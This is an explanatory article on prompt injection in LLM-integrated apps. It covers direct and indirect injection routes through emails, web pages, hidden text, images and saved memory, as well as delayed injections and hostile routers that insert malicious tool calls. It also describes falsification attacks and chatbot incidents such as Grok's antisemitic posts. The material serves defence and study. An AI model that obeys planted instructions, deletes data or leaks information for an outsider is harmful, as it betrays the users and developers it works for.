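# Manipulated language model output in apps: offensive content and unauthorised changes to app data

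## What does an app do with a language model's response?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and generates more text to follow it. Developers now build LLMs into ordinary software, such as mail programs that summarise long threads, online shops with a chat window, and apps that sort a user's notes. An LLM-integrated app sends text to a model and uses the model's response in its own features. The response may be a paragraph for the user to read, a set of values for the app's database, or a request to run one of the app's functions.

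Whoever can influence the response can therefore influence the app. Google's *Mitigate prompt injection attacks*, a guide for Android developers, lists consequences that include an app producing offensive language or misinformation, and someone tricking a task manager's model into deleting all of a user's tasks. The first affects what appears on the screen and the second affects stored data, but both happen because a prompt shapes the response and the app's code then uses it.

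### One request to a to-do app

In an invented example, a person who looks after a small community hall keeps 200 tasks in a to-do app, spread over several lists. Most of the lists are private, but anyone with the link can add a task to the one called Repairs, so that people who rent the hall can report problems such as a dripping tap. The app also has a text box for requests in ordinary language, which an LLM processes.

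The user types a request to check Repairs for anything urgent and put it on tomorrow's list. The app's code includes this request in a longer text, the prompt, which it sends to the model. The prompt opens with instructions the developer wrote in advance, telling the model to help with tasks, keep answers short and stay off other subjects. The user's request follows, along with any extra context the developer thought useful, such as today's date and the names of the lists. *Secure your app*, a talk from Apple's 2026 developer conference, describes the same process.

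The model receives only what the developer's code passes to it and cannot read the app's database directly. The instructions, the request and the context all reach it as text, which causes most of the problems described in later sections.

The model's response is also text, and the app can do three things with it. The simplest is to display it. A summary or an answer appears in a chat bubble, under the app's name and in its typeface, so most users will attribute it to the app.

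The app can also parse the response into fields that its code can use. If the user types "dentist Tuesday at three", the code extracts a title, a date and a time from the model's response and writes them into a new record, without anyone having to read the response. Developers usually require a fixed format and check that the response follows it. This check is useful, but it can only confirm that a field contains a date, not that the date is correct.

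Third, the app can treat the response as a request to run a function, which is how a model can change app data.

### Tools

A tool is a function that an app makes available to a model, and a tool call is the model's structured request to run that function. Apple's Foundation Models framework is a convenient example because its parts are clearly separate. It is the programming interface that apps on Apple devices use to access language models. Apple introduced it in 2025 with an on-device model and added support for models that run on servers in 2026.

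A tool in this framework has a name, a description, arguments whose values the model fills in, and an implementation. The sample tool in Apple's *Expanding generation with tool calling* is named "searchBreadDatabase" and searches a collection of bread recipes. Its description is a single sentence about what it searches. Its arguments are a search term, which can be any text, and the number of recipes to fetch, which must be between one and six. The implementation is the code that looks up the recipes and returns them.

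Apple's *Tool* reference page explains that a tool's name, description and argument details go into the prompt so that the model can choose which tool to call. The tool's implementation stays in the app as ordinary code and runs there with whatever access the developer has given it. When a model is said to have deleted a user's tasks, it has produced text that names a delete function and some task numbers, and the app's code has deleted the tasks. This is one reason why it makes sense for Google's *Mitigate AI risks in your app* to hold developers responsible for safeguards against harmful calls.

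In the bread example, the developer controls only part of the tool call. The framework generates arguments that fit the types the developer declared, so the model cannot request 5,000 recipes, but the model supplies the search term as free text. By default, the model also determines when to call a tool. Apple offers developers three modes: the model may call tools, must call at least one before it answers, or cannot call any. The last suits requests such as summarising recipes that are already in the conversation. In the default mode, developers influence when a tool runs largely through the wording of the instructions and descriptions, which the model may not follow as intended.

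The to-do app has four tools.

| Tool | Arguments | What the app's code does |
|---|---|---|
| List tasks | A list, or all lists | Returns the number, title and due date of each task |
| Add task | Title, list, due date | Writes a new task |
| Delete tasks | One or more task numbers | Removes those tasks for good |
| Share list | A list, an email address | Gives the holder of that address access to the list |

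All but the first of these four calls have side effects, meaning changes that remain after the conversation ends. In its basic form, the app runs each call as soon as it arrives, without asking the user to confirm. A real developer might well be more careful, but starting with the basic version makes it easier to see later what each precaution does.

### The loop

Monday's request needs more than one call, because the model cannot pick out urgent repairs before it has the list. Its first response is therefore a call to the list-tasks tool, with "Repairs" as the argument, and contains nothing for the user. The app's code fetches the eleven tasks on that list, adds them as text to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model.

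The model then generates again from the longer text. This response contains two calls to the add-task tool, one for a leaking boiler valve and one for the dead lamp over the fire exit, both with Tuesday's date. The code saves the two tasks and returns a confirmation. The third response is an ordinary sentence telling the user what is now on the list for tomorrow, and the app displays it.

This cycle is called the agent loop. The model names an action, the app's code carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, repeating until the model produces a final answer. An agent, in this sense, is a model running in such a loop. The model can make calls in sequence, using the output of one as the input of the next, or make several at once, as when a weather assistant looks up several cities. The sample app in Apple's talk does more than the hall's to-do list. From one request to organise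 a tea party, it checks the calendar for a date, picks guests and teas from friends' profiles, and places the order.

In the Monday example, the user typed one sentence and none of the arguments. The model supplied the titles and dates and judged what counted as urgent. Some of the text that shaped those choices came from people who rent the hall. It entered the loop through a tool result after the user had pressed return, and the user may never have looked at it. Text that an outsider could have written is called untrusted content. The untrusted content in this example was useful and harmless, which is why the developer let it in.

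Apple's framework records all this in a transcript, with separate entry types for instructions, prompts, tool calls, tool outputs, reasoning and responses, so a developer can reconstruct which call followed which piece of text. If a tool fails midway, the framework by default rolls the transcript back to an earlier valid state, but this does not undo changes to the app's data. A task that an earlier call deleted stays deleted unless the developer has written code to restore it.

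### When the assistant belongs to someone else

In the examples so far, the app's developer writes the instructions, chooses the context and runs the loop. An app can also offer its functions to an assistant that another company controls. On Apple's devices, developers do this with App Intents, a framework that makes an app's actions and content available to the rest of the system, including Siri.

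An app intent describes one action. According to Apple's *Getting started with the App Intents framework*, it declares the parameters it needs, has a title that the system can display, does its work in a method called "perform", and returns a result or an error. The developer also defines app entities, which are lightweight versions of the app's data objects, such as a message, a contact or a task. The developer decides which actions and data to expose. An intent closely resembles a tool, and Apple's engineers speak of an intent joining Siri's toolbox.

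Apple's *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas*, another 2026 conference talk, follows a request through a sample messaging app called UnicornChat. The user asks Siri to message a contact named Glow and dictates a question to send. Siri matches "Glow" to a contact entity, fills in the recipient and the text, and invokes the app's send-message intent, which sends the message without opening the app. Siri can do this because the intent follows a schema, a standard description of a common action that Siri already has. Apple's *App schema domains* groups these schemas by subject, including mail, photos, calendars and reminders. The to-do app's functions fit naturally under reminders.

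In this arrangement, Siri's model chooses the intent and fills in the parameters, and the developer doesn't write Siri's instructions or the rest of the context. That context can include what is on the screen and content from other apps. For example, a user can ask Siri to email someone a reply that arrived in UnicornChat. Siri might therefore call the to-do app because of text that the to-do app never handled.

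Siri will also soon be able to use more app functions. Until recently, its new version, Siri AI, could use an app's action only if the action fit one of Apple's schemas. In November 2026 Apple released a developer preview that removes this restriction. Apple promises that Siri AI can carry out any custom action a developer has built, such as booking a reservation or placing an order, according to the announcement reproduced in Tsai's *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers* (2026). Developers can also supply "skills", text files that guide Siri through several actions. Siri reads these files while it works on a request, according to the journalist Federico Viticci, whom Tsai quotes. For now only developers can use these features, but Apple will open App Store submissions for such apps in the spring, according to ETV Bharat's *Apple Expands Siri AI App-Integration To All Developers* (2026).

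### Three causes of a bad response

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its developer did not intend. It is direct when the user types the text, and indirect when the text is in other content the model reads, such as a web page, an email or the result of a tool call.

A model can also give a bad response without an injection. Suppose the chat window on a shop's website insults a customer. The same words could have several causes. An outsider may have planted instructions in a product review that the model read while looking for an answer, in which case both the customer and the shop are victims. Or the customer may have coaxed the model into the insult in order to post a screenshot, which embarrasses the shop and hurts hardly anyone else. Or the model may have produced the insult without anyone steering it, since models sometimes produce offensive or false text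 on their own.

Apple's *Secure your app* makes much the same distinctions. It covers external attackers and leaves out model safety (whether a model's output is safe) and attempts to get round a model's built-in restrictions. These distinctions are useful because the remedies differ. Keeping strangers' text away from the model would have prevented only the first of the three insults. For the same reason, "manipulated response" here means a response that an outsider steered, or that a user steered against the developer's rules, and excludes plain error.

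The boundaries are not always clear. A user can paste in an injection that a stranger wrote, and the stranger is still the attacker. An error can also do as much damage as an attack. A delete call with the wrong task numbers removes the same tasks whether the numbers came from an attacker's instruction or from the model misreading the user's request. The app's code receives the same call in both cases, so to find the cause, someone has to search the transcript for an instruction that the user never gave. If the app keeps no transcript, the developer can only guess.

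## How can an outsider gain control of the response?

An outsider usually has no access to the developer's instructions or the user's account, but can often write text that the app later puts into the prompt. This can be enough to control the response, because the model cannot reliably identify whose instructions it should follow.

### Why models confuse instructions with data

Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. It converts the developer's instructions, the user's request and the eleven entries from the Repairs list in the same way and joins them into one sequence. The word "delete" gets the same numbers whether the developer or a stranger typed it. The model then uses the sequence to predict the response one token at a time.

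SQL injection is a related attack on databases, in which someone types database commands into a form and a badly written program passes them on as part of its own command. Developers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database never runs the data. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that LLMs have no equivalent and that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. The article recommends thinking of the model as a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. A person who reports a dripping tap cannot delete the hall's tasks, but the model can, and because the report goes into its prompt, instructions in the report could cause it to do so.

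Model providers try to supply the missing distinction through training. They label each part of the prompt as system text (the developer's instructions), user text or tool output, and train the model to give system text the most authority and tool output the least. This ranking is called the instruction hierarchy. The labels are tokens in the same sequence as the rest of the prompt, so their effect depends on how well the model has learned to use them.

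In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how the labels affect the internal activity of several models. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from that activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then gave the models text that sounded like a user but carried the tool label. In three of the models, the classifier put the probability that this was user text at 79 to 88 percent. Sounding like a user had much the same effect inside the model as having the user label, and when the two conflicted, the sound of the text usually had more influence. This confusion also predicted whether attacks would succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time where the measured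 confusion was lowest and 70 percent where it was highest.

The order of the text matters too. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on harmless instructions that conflicted, such as different ways to write a field name. The tests varied only how each instruction arrived. When two instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72 to 95 percent of the replies that followed either one. When they were in separate messages, the figure was 23 to 63 percent. In most conflicts between later text and an instruction at the start of the system message, where developers normally put theirs, every Qwen model tested followed the later text. OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly followed the system instruction when they took an action. In conflicts between two instructions, fewer than 3 percent of replies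 mentioned the disagreement or hedged. The tests included no attacks and no large commercial models, so the figures don't show how often an attacker would succeed. They do suggest that a developer shouldn't rely on the system label alone.

Could better training close the gap completely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it could not. Their proof considers the best possible guess about whether a piece of the model's internal representation came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally common, the probability that this guess is wrong is

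P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of representation have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, the best guess still fails once in a hundred times, and an attacker would go looking for that one. For single tokens the overlap is obvious, since everyone uses the word "delete". But in the deeper layers, where the model combines each word with its context, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and do not prove it. The measurements by Ye and colleagues make the assumption plausible, though plausible is less than the word "proof" promises. The result also leaves out designs in which ordinary code outside the model decides whether a tool may run.

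### The first account of indirect injection

People who first discussed prompt injection assumed the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first full account of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker is someone other than the user. They tried the attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, and on test apps with mock tools for email, search and memory.

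Those mock tools have since become ordinary product features, and researchers now test attacks on real products. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists successful demonstrations through public documents, Slack channels and issue reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. Models have also improved. Five of the six that Ye and colleagues tested as agents ignored nearly every plain injected command, but a better disguised version worked more than half the time on all six. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) still describes defending models against such attacks as a hard, open problem.

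### Ways into the prompt

Anyone who can type into an app's text box can attempt a direct injection without anyone else's involvement. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, gives the example of someone who gets a customer support chatbot to ignore its rules, search private records and send emails. In the to-do app, a user who did this would mostly be attacking their own tasks. But users can also paste in text that someone else wrote. Greshake and colleagues mention an exploit in which a website adds a prompt to the text that a visitor copies from it. If a user copies a cleaning rota from such a site and pastes it into the to-do app, they deliver the injection themselves, and the attacker needs only a web page.

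To attack an app that handles mail, an outsider needs an email address. OpenAI describes a user who asks an agent to answer the emails that arrived overnight. One of them misleads the model into finding the user's bank statements and sending them to the attacker. The user's request brings the email's text into the prompt, so the user doesn't have to open the email or click on a link. Shared documents and calendar invitations work in the same way. Ye and colleagues cite an attack that started with an invitation and could turn on a victim's boiler.

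An attacker who doesn't know the victim can post text publicly and wait for a tool to retrieve it. In another of OpenAI's examples, the attacker plants text in an apartment listing, and an agent researching apartments recommends that listing regardless of what the user asked for. The user only has to ask a question that leads the agent to the page. The text can also be hidden. Greshake and colleagues put instructions in a part of a page's code that browsers don't display, and Bing Chat followed them when it read the page from the browser's sidebar.

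The Repairs list is a small version of the same route. Larger apps often search a store of documents and add the best matches to the prompt. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) points out that an attacker of such an app need only alter one document and wait for an ordinary question to retrieve it. This requires permission to edit the store, which an outsider might not have.

Images and files can contain text that a person overlooks and the model processes. OWASP warns that an injection can work without being visible to people, as long as the model can parse it. In David C's example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV so that a recruiter's system approves it for interview. For the hall, an attacker could use a photo of a broken window with faint lettering along the frame. In both cases, the attacker must be able to send or upload a file, and the user has to ask the app to look at it.

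Some apps let the model save notes for later conversations, such as a user's preferences. An attacker usually can't write to this stored memory directly, so they first have to get text into the prompt by one of the other routes and have the model save it. The app then adds the saved text to the prompt in later conversations.

### Text that waits

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this with a test app that could save notes. In the first session, planted text caused the model to store part of the attack. The researchers then reset the app, which behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory. The model then followed the attacker's instructions again, which in this test only gave it a pirate accent. The user's request was innocent, and the attacker did not need to be involved in the second session. Ordinary app records can also carry text from one request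 to another.

Planted text can affect later replies even if the app has no memory feature. The app normally sends the earlier conversation back to the model with each new message, so an entry the model has read is still in the prompt when the user types "thanks" five minutes later. An attacker can word the planted text so that the model acts only after a reply like that. In the tests on Bing Chat, injected instructions often stayed in effect for the whole session, and if the user didn't reveal their name at first, the chatbot could ask again later.

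Suppose the developer blocks all deletions while the model is answering a question about Repairs, then lifts the block when the user sends another message. An injection that waits for that message can still delete tasks. The delay also makes the injection harder to trace, because the user has little reason to connect the missing tasks with a list they looked at earlier.

### When the model answers correctly

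All of these routes change what the model generates. Someone who controls the connection between the app and the model can instead alter the response on its way back to the app.

Many developers send their requests through a router, a service that forwards them to models from several companies. A router lets a developer use one key for all the models, sometimes at a lower price or from a region where the provider doesn't sell directly. Encryption does not prevent the router from reading the traffic, because the developer's encrypted connection ends at the router. The router decrypts the request and sends it to the provider over a second encrypted connection, then handles the response the same way in reverse. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains, this gives the router the prompt, the response and every tool call as readable text. It could replace a correct call to add one task with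 a call to delete forty.

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested whether routers do this in *Your Agent Is Mine*. They bought access to 28 paid routers from online marketplaces and shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), an account of the full paper, they ran a coding agent through each router in an isolated environment, executed every tool call and watched the effects. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code. Two of the nine hid this behind triggers. One behaved normally for its first 50 requests, and the other inserted code only when an agent was running without human approval on projects in certain programming languages. Seventeen routers also touched decoy cloud credentials that the researchers had planted, and one drained a decoy cryptocurrency wallet.

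Nine out of 428 is about 2 percent, but the sample came mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities and left out enterprise services, so it gives little idea of the risk with an established company. In a later test, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 routers that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 and confirmed no injection in 3,332 responses. Four of the routers returned tool calls even though the request had disabled them, and an app that runs every call on arrival would have carried them out. None returned such calls when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. This sample wasn't random either, and the simple, standalone requests could have missed a router that tampers with responses only when an agent is at work.

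An attacker can operate a router or break into one, and it doesn't have to be the router the developer chose. Routers often buy access from other routers, and the developer sees only the first. When Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured decoy routers, other people's traffic soon passed through them, including 440 coding sessions, 401 of which ran tool calls without asking for approval. The user only has to use the app, and usually can't know that a router is involved.

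A hostile router can alter a response after the model has produced it. Defences against prompt injection don't address this, because they search the prompt for planted instructions or train the model to ignore them, and here the prompt contains none. For *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a hostile router and used it to insert 400 malicious tool calls into responses on their way to four coding agents. With only their built-in protections, the agents blocked none of the calls. Some had automatic review switched on, but the review request went through the same router. When the researchers added a separate reviewing model and connected to it directly, it blocked 39 to 64 percent of the calls, depending on the model and on how well the router disguised the change. A list of approved websites and software packages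 blocked 31 to 44 percent.

Such checks can flag an action that looks dangerous, but they can't show whether the call came from the model. Liu and colleagues propose that providers sign each response, much as mail servers sign email, so that the app can verify a tool call before running it. They found no major provider that did this. Without a signature, the to-do app's transcript would record the forty deletions as the model's call, and a developer who searched it for a planted instruction would find nothing. The evidence that the model hadn't made the call would be in the provider's logs, if the provider kept them.

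## How does a manipulated response put offensive or false content in an app?

An injection can insult the user just by changing a sentence in the model's response. This is easier than deleting the user's tasks, which requires making the model call a particular tool with valid task numbers. Most LLM-integrated apps display text from the model, so an injected insult can reach the user even in an app with no tools, and the attacker doesn't need to know how the app stores its data.

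### The app's own voice

An answer from the hall's to-do app doesn't show which parts came from the developer's instructions, the user's own tasks or a stranger's entry. Suppose someone adds an entry to the Repairs list claiming that the hall has a new plumber who wants payment in advance. A user who opens the list knows that anyone with the link could have written the entry. If the assistant repeats the claim in a summary of the week, the user sees it under the app's name, next to an accurate reminder about the boiler, with no sign that a stranger may have written it.

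Air Canada's chatbot described a policy that did not exist, and when the airline refused to honour the advice, a customer named Moffatt sued and won. According to the University of Sydney's *Woolworths AI agent rambled about its mother* (2026), the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ruled that a chatbot is part of the company's website and that the company owns its outputs. The case involved no injection, so it doesn't settle who would be liable for a response that an outsider had manipulated. But an injected response also appears on the company's website, so the company would probably struggle to disown it.

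### Who the content harms

An outsider can use a prompt injection to make the app show abusive content to the user. The user did nothing to cause it and may be a child, or someone who came to the app for help. The user can at least see that something is wrong and report it.

When a user provokes an insult and posts it online, other people see that it came from a company's product but may not see the messages that led to it. Users baited chatbots before LLM-integrated apps existed. In 2016, Twitter users baited Microsoft's chatbot Tay into making racist and antisemitic statements within a day of its release, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

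Plausible falsehoods are harder to notice. An injection in the Repairs list could make the assistant leave the dead lamp over the fire exit out of its summary. It could make the assistant recommend one electrician over another, much as the planted apartment listing in OpenAI's example won an undeserved recommendation. Or it could make the assistant tell the user that their session has expired and give them a sign-in link that leads to the attacker's page. This last trick is phishing, which usually depends on a message that imitates a trusted company, but here the trusted app delivers the message itself. All three responses would be polite and well written, and the user would have to check the original entries to find the fault.

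The best-known public cases involve offensive content, perhaps because people notice insults and share them. Researchers have also forced offensive output from Gemini and Apple Intelligence, which a later section covers. In the incidents that made the news, the cause was usually internal rather than an outside attacker.

### Chatbots that users provoked

In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a customer of the British parcel firm DPD, couldn't get its support chatbot to help with a missing parcel and started testing what else it would do. He asked it to recommend better delivery firms and to exaggerate its hatred of DPD. The chatbot called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world, criticised it in a haiku and swore at him. One of his posts about the exchange reached 800,000 views in 24 hours, according to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*.

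DPD blamed an error after a system update the day before, and disabled the AI part of the chat while it worked on a repair. The user asked for these responses, but if DPD's account is right, the company made them possible with the update, because the AI element had worked for years before that. DPD's statement, which Fortune (2024) also carried, did not explain what had changed, so nobody outside the firm can tell whether the update removed a safeguard or whether customers had never tried this before.

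Epic Games added an AI-voiced Darth Vader to its game Fortnite in May 2025. Players could talk to him, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model generated his replies. Epic told Game File (*AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*) that it had written instructions and built filters to prevent replies that broke its rules or could harm players. Vader still swore within hours of his release. In a clip that Kotaku describes, a streamer asked him a question containing a swear word, and he repeated the word while scolding the streamer for vulgarity.

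Fortnite's AI Darth Vader repeated a word that the user had supplied, in a sentence that expressed disapproval of it, and Epic's safeguards let it through. In a statement in GamesRadar's *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*, Epic said it changed the system within 30 minutes and that the problem shouldn't happen again. Vader was already designed to leave the team of anyone who repeatedly tries to make him break the rules, and that player can't recruit him again in the same session. When Epic let other creators build AI characters for Fortnite in April 2026, it threatened permanent bans for attempts to bypass the filters, as Outlook Respawn's *Epic Launches AI Voice NPCs & Disney Shooter in Fortnite UEFN* (2026) reports. These penalties can discourage a user who wants a funny clip, but they don't affect an outsider who has no account.

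### Grok and the posts it answered

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to users in public on the social network X, so a bad response reaches many people besides the person who asked. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI later published an explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. An update late on 7 July had brought a set of outdated instructions back into use. xAI's engineers ran experiments to find which lines were responsible and identified three. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and the last told it to reply like a human and be engaging. With these lines in place, Grok gave more weight to earlier posts in a thread than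 to its rules about acceptable content. If the thread contained hate speech, Grok tended to continue in the same spirit.

This resembles indirect injection, since strangers' text entered the prompt and shaped the reply. But the strangers didn't have to write any instructions, because xAI had already told the model to match their tone. A developer who asks an assistant to match the style of a customer's message runs the same risk on a smaller scale.

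The update was live for 16 hours. xAI paused Grok's replies, removed the old code and published the new system prompt. It also began deleting the posts, according to *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal* (Burke, 2025).

Musk attributed the posts to Grok being "too compliant to user prompts". Users did provoke some of them, but Engadget notes that Grok made Nazi references in some replies without prompting. xAI played a larger part. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the preceding holiday weekend and told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. This change was deliberate, whereas xAI describes the return of the old instructions as an accident. xAI was responsible for both, though outside observers can't separate their effects.

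A change to the instructions can also shift a model's answers in ways that a reader who sees only one answer would not notice. The New York Times asked Grok a set of political questions under successive versions of its prompt. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions by 11 July, and most of the changes came from short additions to the prompt. Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion.

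Operators have to protect their own instructions as well as check the text that outsiders supply. Two months before the antisemitic posts, Grok had repeatedly raised false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Michigan Public reports that xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. If that is accurate, someone with access to the prompt changed Grok's output without using prompt injection.

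### False headlines without an attacker

Apple's notification summaries show that displaying model output this way can do harm even without an attack. The feature used a language model to condense several alerts into one line on the phone's lock screen. In December 2024 it condensed BBC news alerts into the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. It also reduced a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested" (Willison, 2024).

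The model directly caused the errors by losing a distinction in the original text, between a warrant and an arrest in the second case, and no one had manipulated it. Willison understood that a small model running on the phone wrote the summaries, and he argued that headlines need a human reviewer because there are so many ways to get them wrong. Apple's design made the errors worse. The notifications appeared to come from the news organisations' own apps, as the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* (2025) explains, so readers saw the BBC's logo beside a false sentence that the BBC had not written and could not correct.

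The BBC complained in December. In January Apple promised an update that would make clearer when AI had written a summary, but critics replied that clearer labels would not make the headlines accurate. On 16 January 2025 Apple suspended the feature for news and entertainment apps. It kept the summaries for other apps but put them in italics, added a warning that they might contain mistakes and let users turn them off from the lock screen, according to The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface*.

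Italics help a reader attribute the words to the right author instead of the app, but they don't help the reader tell a true summary from a false one. An attacker who could plant text in an alert would benefit from the same display, since the reader would see the same kind of confident, ordinary sentence.

### Falsified documents

In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) tested how often someone can deliberately produce such a falsehood by planting text in documents that companies use to show that their goods are safe, correctly classified or fit for sale. Their six tasks included summarising a chemical's hazards from a supplier's safety sheet, writing a quality-control report from an inspector's notes, and extracting prices and terms from a vendor's offer. Other software or staff might act on the results without reading the source, as with the to-do app's parsed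 records.

The researchers made five synthetic source documents for each task and gave them to five models. They either hid an instruction at a random place in the source document or added it to the end of the prompt. Each instruction told the model to override the task, leave out information, falsify a value, break the required format, or leak something confidential. Each attack included a recognisable marker, and a program searched the output for it.

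Of 3,000 attacks, 1,953 (65.1 percent) succeeded. The success rate was 84 to 90 percent against three small open-weight models that are now old, 56 percent against GPT-4o, and 11 percent against a Claude Sonnet model. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on which models were tested.

Falsification was the most successful kind of attack on every task, with rates from 74 percent for vendor offers to 97 percent for maintenance orders. GPT-4o accepted the false value every time. Claude accepted 45 percent of the falsifications, although attacks with each of the other four aims succeeded against it 5 percent of the time or less. Watson and colleagues suggest that falsification works because it looks like a normal correction. The planted text can claim that a number in the document is wrong and give another, as real documents do, without telling the model to disobey anyone.

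Attackers also differ in which text they can change. A supplier who writes a safety sheet can hide text in that sheet but normally can't add a line to the end of the customer's prompt. The relevant average for such an attacker is 57.0 percent, the rate for text hidden in documents, rather than 73.2 percent, the rate for text added to the prompt.

The paper gives the Claude model's version as 4.6 in one place and 5 in another. It also describes three variants of each attack, which would make 4,500 trials, not 3,000. The program that searched for markers could have counted a document that mentioned a planted value only to reject it. These problems are unlikely to eliminate the gap between falsification and the other attacks on Claude, but the exact percentages may be somewhat off.

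Claude did not always avoid the problems it detected. In one output, it noted that the vendor's document contained an instruction to change the price to one cent, and it kept the correct total of $11,040. In another, it warned that a confidential reference number seemed out of place, but leaked the number by including it in the warning.

### Where a filter can sit

An output filter checks a response and can block it before the user receives it. Much of the protection comes from training the model to refuse certain requests. A provider or a separate moderation service can then run a check outside the model, and the developer can add another in the app, each with access to different information.

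| Place | What it can examine | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| In the model | The whole prompt, and the response as the model generates it | Knowledge of how the app will use the response; the same injection may also influence its judgement |
| Around the model | The response, and usually the prompt | The app's records, its screen and its rules, unless the developer supplies them |
| In the app | The response as it arrives, the user's settings and the original records | Any understanding of meaning, unless the developer adds another model |

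Only a check in the app can examine text that a hostile router has changed on its way back to the app. The app also has facts that general filters need but lack, such as the vendor's quoted price or whether the user is a child. In *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Aquino (2026) advises Android developers to add their own checks on input and output rather than rely only on a model's built-in filters.

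Google calls lists of bad words brittle and recommends treating all model output as untrusted. An app that expects a short summary can check the response's length and reject unexpected commands or code, which matters most if the app renders the response as a web page. A false summary can still pass these checks because they test only its form.

Some offensive replies would also pass a word filter. According to Game File, a Fortnite player who claimed to have asked Vader whether he spoke Spanish got the reply that the language was useful for smugglers and had little strategic value. That reply contains no words that belong on a banned list, but it offends because of who might hear it and because it comes from a well-known brand. In another clip, Vader told a player to lose interest in a Jeep that was in the game under an official licence, a remark that would bother only Epic's business partner.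 Epic could write a rule against either remark after hearing it, but it could hardly have listed every such remark in advance.

Falsehoods are even harder to catch, since the wording may look harmless. For example, a response might include "The boiler is safe to use" when the person who reported the fault smelled gas. A filter that examines only the response can't detect this error. Comparing the response with the original report might reveal it, but planted text can corrupt the report too. Watson and colleagues therefore recommend checking generated documents against several independent sources, along with careful human review.

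### What strict filters cost

A stricter filter blocks more bad text but also more good text. *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word ‘virgin’* (Hogg, 2025) reports that Virgin Money, a British bank, apologised in January 2025 after its chatbot scolded a customer for typing "virgin". The chatbot had apparently treated part of the bank's own name as an insult. In the hall's app, a crude word filter could block a report about a stuck stopcock because "stopcock" contains "cock".

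A filter that wrongly blocks only a small share of harmless responses can still block more harmless responses than offensive ones. Suppose a hypothetical app displays 10,000 responses a day, of which 10 are offensive. If a filter catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest, it blocks about 100 harmless responses a day, or 11 for every offensive one it stops. The developer could loosen the filter, but then more offensive responses would get through. Which error is worse depends on the app. Losing some harmless jokes is acceptable in a children's game, but a medical app that withholds a correct answer because the answer names a body part may do more harm than one that occasionally swears.

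Instead of blocking a response, the app can also ask the model to try again or show the original text in place of the summary. For the Repairs list, the original text would take the user a minute to read.

### What Google Play requires

For apps distributed through Google Play, the main Android app store, Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy requires those that generate content to prevent material the store already restricts, such as content that exploits children or enables deception. The apps must also let users report offensive content without leaving the app, and Google expects developers to use those reports to improve their filters. Users can report content only after it appears, and reporting works best when they recognise the content as bad, so few would report a false summary that seemed correct.

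Google also tests apps repeatedly after publication, because generated content can change without a new version of the app. Aquino describes this testing when discussing sexual images made without the subject's consent. Aquino also asks developers to give reviewers full access to AI features and keep records of their own safety tests.

The policy makes developers responsible for offensive output, but it doesn't cover every app with a language model. It applies to apps in which a chatbot is a central feature, and to apps that generate images or imitate real people's voices. Google currently excludes productivity apps that use AI to improve an existing feature, such as suggested email drafts, and apps whose only feature is to summarise text that AI did not write. The hall's to-do app and an app that only summarised the news would therefore probably fall outside this policy. The store's other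 rules still apply to excluded apps.

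## How does a manipulated response change an app's data through tool calls?

A tool call takes effect when the app's code runs it, possibly before the user has seen any text, whereas a misleading summary does no harm until someone acts on it. To change the app's data through a tool call, an attacker has to influence which function the call names or which arguments it passes.

### A changed action or a changed argument

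Apple calls these attacks action poisoning and data poisoning. In its example of action poisoning, a user asks for a summary of an email, but planted text leads the model to open a malicious web page with the email's contents added to the address, so the attacker receives them. In its example of data poisoning, a user wants to send a message to their mother, but the model sends one to the attacker instead.

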